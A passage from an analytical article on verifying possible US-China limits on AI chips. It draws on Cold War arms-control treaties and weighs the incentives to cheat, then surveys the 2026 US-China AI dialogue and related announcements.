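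That result also depends on whether B expects A to carry out the punishment. If B thinks there is only an even chance of that, the expected penalty for being caught falls from 20 points to 10. Hiding 5 per cent then becomes worthwhile again, with an expected gain of 1.6 points, even at the higher rate of detection. Inspectors who find B's secret site achieve little if A's government is too dependent on trade with B to respond.

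Clean inspections would also do little to reassure A. Suppose A initially sees a 10 per cent chance that B has hidden 5 per cent of its chips, and inspectors would catch such cheating 41 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, A should still see a 6 per cent chance that B is cheating. In reality the sites would not be independent, since a single defector could reveal them all.

### Does the type of government matter after all?

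A defender of the chip controls could object that the character of the state still matters. An American company that hid five data centres would have to worry about employees, journalists and members of Congress, while a Chinese one would have much less to fear from them. If that doubled the chance of finding each site in the United States, the same treaty would deter the Americans from cheating and tempt the Chinese to do it. The objection also applies to whether a government keeps its word. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as "low".

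The usual reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons without trusting each other. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* says the main agreements relied on ceilings, timetables, verification and phased reductions. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had and checked each other's compliance by satellite. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a factory in the other's territory. The New START treaty of 2010 gave every missile a unique number, much like Belfield's chip register, and American inspectors visited bases in Vladimir Putin's Russia for nine years.

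Cheating was still possible under these agreements. In 1983, American satellites spotted a radar the size of a large building in Siberia. It broke a treaty on missile defence, and Soviet leaders did not admit this until 1989. A structure that large is easy to find, but the secret Soviet biological weapons programme lasted for about two decades under a treaty that had no inspections. Data centres are also relatively easy to find, but chips are harder to track because they are small and numerous. Companies have sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s since 2022, whereas the 1987 treaty covered fewer than 3,000 missiles.

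The type of government also affected what each country would allow. Soviet leaders refused intrusive inspections for decades and accepted them only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was also opening up the country in other ways. Putin's government suspended New START in 2023. But democracies can be unreliable partners too. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. China would have to consider what the next American president might do.

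Chinese officials may draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange between its author and a counterpart in Beijing. When the author reminded him or her that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination over more than a decade, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Arms control between hostile states shows that inspections can remove much of the need for trust, provided both governments let the inspectors in. Chip inspections would have to be more intrusive in the country where fewer people are free to report a violation, and its government would probably object to them most.

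### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting their first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg reported that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that week.

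The two governments accepted the idea later that week and named their talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

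Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this would not affect the competition between them (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of the written statements from the meeting mention the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

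Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change from September, when Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

None of these announcements includes a limit on computing power, an inspection or a penalty. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, would consider that a sensible start. They want experts to compare safety tests and ways of reducing risk, with no binding commitments and no discussion of export controls. Salib takes nearly the opposite approach and would use economic pressure to get a deal. The US and China have begun with alerts, but Amodei suggested to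 the Security Council that governments first make a small agreement, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify it, and only then build a global alert system.

Their armed forces have held more detailed talks on avoiding accidents, including two days in Washington on crisis communications and three in Shanghai on dangerous encounters at sea. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress is slow because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, for the fourth time this year.
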